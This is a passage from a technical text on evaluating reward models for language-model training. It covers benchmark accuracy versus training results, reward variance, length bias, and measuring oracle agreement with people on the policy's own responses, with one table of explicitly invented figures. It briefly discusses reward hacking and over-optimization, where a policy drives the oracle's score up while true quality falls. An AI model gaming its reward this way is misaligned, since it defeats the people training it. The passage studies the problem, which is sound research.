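### Why accuracy on fixed pairs can fail

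The two responses in a benchmark pair often differ a lot in quality, whereas two responses from the same policy may differ only slightly. A reward model can rank benchmark pairs accurately but still do poorly on the policy's responses. This could be one reason why the ranking of the policies trained with the general preference model didn't match the ranking of their oracles on RewardBench.

Benchmarks can also miss the mistakes that cause over-optimization, since answers that the oracle overrates may be rare in the benchmark but common after training. PPE's best-of-$K$ tests show over-optimization beginning without any training. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among Claude 3 Haiku's responses, its average score peaked at 56.5% correct and then fell to 46.2% at 32 responses, because a larger set gave it more chances to pick a wrong answer that it overrated. On Llama 3 8B's responses, the score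 fell only from 60.8% to 58.1%, so the size of the problem depends on which model wrote the responses.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two language models as reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two reward models had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

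If a policy can exploit any weak area, an oracle's worst category should matter more than its average. Frick and colleagues found some support for this when they scored each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt, which raised the correlation between accuracy and the Arena score to 0.80. But some errors do no harm, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains why for policy-gradient training. Its accuracy measures weight mistakes by their likely harm and usually predict training results better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation can still be weak.

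### Reward variance: an accurate oracle can teach slowly

Even an oracle that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for responses that the policy is likely to give:

$$V = \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big].$$

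The effect is easiest to see in a policy with a separate adjustable number, $\theta_y$, for each response. If the probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\nabla \bar r\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2 \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2 \le V.$$

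When the variance is small, the gradient must be small too. Suppose a policy gives A and B half the time each. Rewards of 1 and 0 produce a gradient of 0.25 for A, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 produce one of only 0.005, even though both sets of rewards rank A first. Putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because the model that gives 0.51 and 0.49 may use most of its range on very bad responses that this policy never gives.

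Razin and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary language models. They prove that, with other quantities fixed, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance $V$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound holds for any reward, including the true one that the oracle stands in for.

For the simplified policy above, whatever its starting point, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can improve it fast. The inaccurate one does this by giving a high reward to a single good response and ranking nearly everything else wrongly. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since rewards that separate one policy's responses may hardly separate another's.

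To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with policy gradients and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs of the policy's own responses and pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but compressed the gaps between scores. All the scores were on the same scale.

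| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM's ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

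The perfectly accurate model with small reward gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect models worked better than ArmoRM. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

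The negative correlations are partly a product of the design, which includes an artificial model with perfect accuracy and little variance. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark can also mislead, since the trained model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback has the lowest on the policy's responses. Reward models of this kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the oracle's score rises while the true reward falls.

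High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate.

How much the variance of the oracle's scores matters depends on the training method. DPO and INPO use only which response won, so ArmoRM and its compressed copy would select the same pairs and train the same policy, apart from ties. The PPE experiment therefore can't show the effect of variance. Variance matters more for SPPO and Nash-MD because they use the preference probability. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, the Bradley-Terry formula gives 50.5%, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Switching from DPO to SPPO can therefore change how much variance matters, even with the same oracle.

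### Measuring oracle strength on the policy's own responses

A more direct measure of oracle strength is how often the oracle agrees with people on pairs that the policy writes during training. For the policy $\pi_t$ at the start of round $t$,

$$S_t = \Pr_{x,\; y,y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\text{the oracle and a person choose the same response}\big].$$

To estimate the oracle's agreement with people, researchers would sample two responses to each of several hundred held-out prompts, show them to people in random order and compare their choices with the oracle's. A pairwise model or LLM judge should see each pair in both orders. Researchers should repeat this every round because an oracle that judges the starting model's responses well can still fail later. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models were the best at selecting among the Tulu model's responses, yet using them to train it with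 PPO worked poorly. Their accuracy may have fallen as the policy changed, or the gaps between their scores may have been unsuitable for PPO. Measuring agreement and reward variance in each round would help distinguish these explanations.

Overall agreement can also hide a length bias. On PPE's human votes, a rule that always chose the longer answer would have scored 59.8%, higher than three of the nine reward models scored. Using only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer doesn't solve this, because any oracle biased toward short answers would do well on them. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the highest score of the nine on those pairs, 62.7%, but the policy trained with it was rated lowest. It is better to report $S_t$ separately for length-matched pairs, such as those in which the answers differ in length by less than 10%, because length gives the oracle little help there.

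The following numbers are invented. Two oracles, A and B, each train a policy for three rounds. In rounds 1 and 3, people judge 1,000 pairs from each policy, half of them length-matched. The round 1 pairs are the same for both oracles because both policies start from the same model.

| Agreement with people (%) | Oracle A | Oracle B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 90 | 84 |
| Round 1, pairs of different length | 76 | 69 |
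| Round 1, length-matched pairs | 58 | 65 |
| Round 1, all pairs | 67 | 67 |
| Round 3, pairs of different length | 66 | 66 |
| Round 3, length-matched pairs | 52 | 62 |
| Round 3, all pairs | 59 | 64 |

A scores 6 points higher than B on the benchmark. They are equally accurate over the full set of round 1 pairs, but only because A does better where length is a useful clue. On length-matched pairs, B leads by 7 points in round 1 and by 10 in round 3. With 500 such pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so A's 52% in round 3 is indistinguishable from guessing. If a paper had used A for iterative DPO and B for a game objective, a reader would infer from the benchmark scores that the DPO baseline had the stronger oracle, although it had the weaker one.

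A's agreement could also have fallen because its policy's responses had become harder to compare. We can check this by having B judge the round 3 pairs from A's policy. If B agrees with people on 64% of the length-matched pairs, its agreement has fallen only 1 point since round 1, compared with 6 for A. In that case, the pairs are only slightly harder, and most of A's decline comes from its own errors on the responses it encouraged.

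Disagreement between people also limits these figures. If two people chose the same response 70% of the time, and every label had the same independent chance of being wrong, even a perfect oracle would match a single person's choice only 82% of the time. Researchers should have several people judge some of the pairs and report how often they agree. The random pairs in $S_t$ also differ from the best-and-worst pairs that usually enter the loss. A second sample, drawn from the best-and-worst pairs, would measure how many of the training labels people would reverse.
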